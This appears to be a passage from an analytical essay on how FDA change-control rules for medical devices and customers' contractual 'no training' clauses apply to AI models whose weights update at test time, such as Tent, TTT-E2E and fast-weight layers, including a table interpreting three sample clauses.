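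A fast-weight model with a reset can meet one half of the definition of "locked", giving the same result for the same input, while failing the other, not changing with use. Suppose it reads a patient's scans in order and updates after each one. The third scan may get a different result than if the model had read it first. If the input is the whole series, the result is the same every time, apart from rounding, but the model still changes with use until the reset. A frozen chatbot, by contrast, does not change with use but can answer the same question differently each time.

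The FDA now handles planned changes through the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits in its application to market a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application.

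Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the previous version of the guidance, from December 2024, asked manufacturers to describe their planned modifications in the plan, explain how they would develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

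This procedure suits a manufacturer that retrains its classifier every few months, tests it on scans with known diagnoses and releases it only if it passes. Tent would have no known diagnoses to check its updates against, and it would apply each update to the next patients' scans immediately. To fit a device that uses Tent into a plan, the manufacturer would probably have to hold back each update until it passed a test, as Luo and colleagues did, which would make the device adapt more slowly.

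A fast-weight device that resets completely probably needs no plan for its inner-loop updates, because they are part of how the authorized device works. But tests by Ma and colleagues showed that changing the update schedule can make the same file perform much worse. A manufacturer that wants to change the schedule later should therefore include that change in its plan or ask the FDA again.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the concerns include these devices' "potential for continuous adjustment after deployment", and notes that the paper is not policy. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering assessing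 devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, first testing for knowledge and safe behaviour, then looking at evidence from clinical conditions. Doctors keep learning after they qualify, so this approach might suit adaptive devices, provided somebody repeats the assessment.

### Promises not to train on customers' text

Customers may also rely on a provider's contractual promise not to train on their data. Whether a temporary weight update would breach that promise depends on its wording. The table applies three illustrative clauses to a TTT-E2E model that resets after each session, a shared model that keeps its updates, and a frozen model whose provider trains the next version on stored conversations. No court has decided any of these cases, and the table's answers are interpretations of the clauses' wording.

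| The provider promises | TTT-E2E with reset | Shared model that keeps its updates | Frozen model, stored conversations used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to train models on customer content | Arguably breached | Breached | Breached |
| Not to use customer content to improve its services | Probably kept | Probably breached | Breached |
| To use customer content only to serve that customer | Kept | Breached | Breached |

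Read literally, the clause about training gives a customer a good case against TTT-E2E, because the model updates its weights on her text using the pretraining loss. The AI Act's definition of training data would help her, since the updates fit the model's parameters to her text. The provider could reply that customers want such a clause to keep their text out of a model that serves other people, and that the reset does this.

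The provider's argument is stronger for delta-rule layers. If every fast-weight write were training, the provider of a Qwen3.5 model could not process a customer's prompt without breaking its promise not to train. Few people would sign a contract that the provider must break as soon as they use the service, so "train" in that contract must mean something narrower. The argument is weaker for In-Place TTT because its operator can go back to the original transformer and serve customers without updates.

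How the clause about improving services applies depends on what "improve" covers. TTT-E2E's updates improve its predictions for one customer during one session, but they don't improve the service for anyone afterwards. A model that keeps its updates uses one customer's text to serve later customers. Its provider could hardly defend itself by showing that the updates had made the model worse, because the clause concerns the provider's purpose in using the text.

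The clause that limits use to serving the customer applies however training is defined. It permits any update that helps answer her and rules out carrying her text into other people's sessions. It would still let the provider keep a private set of fast weights for her between sessions. If she doesn't want that, the contract should also require the provider to delete everything derived from her text when a session ends. That would include fast weights saved for prefix caching, so she would lose the discount on repeated prompts.
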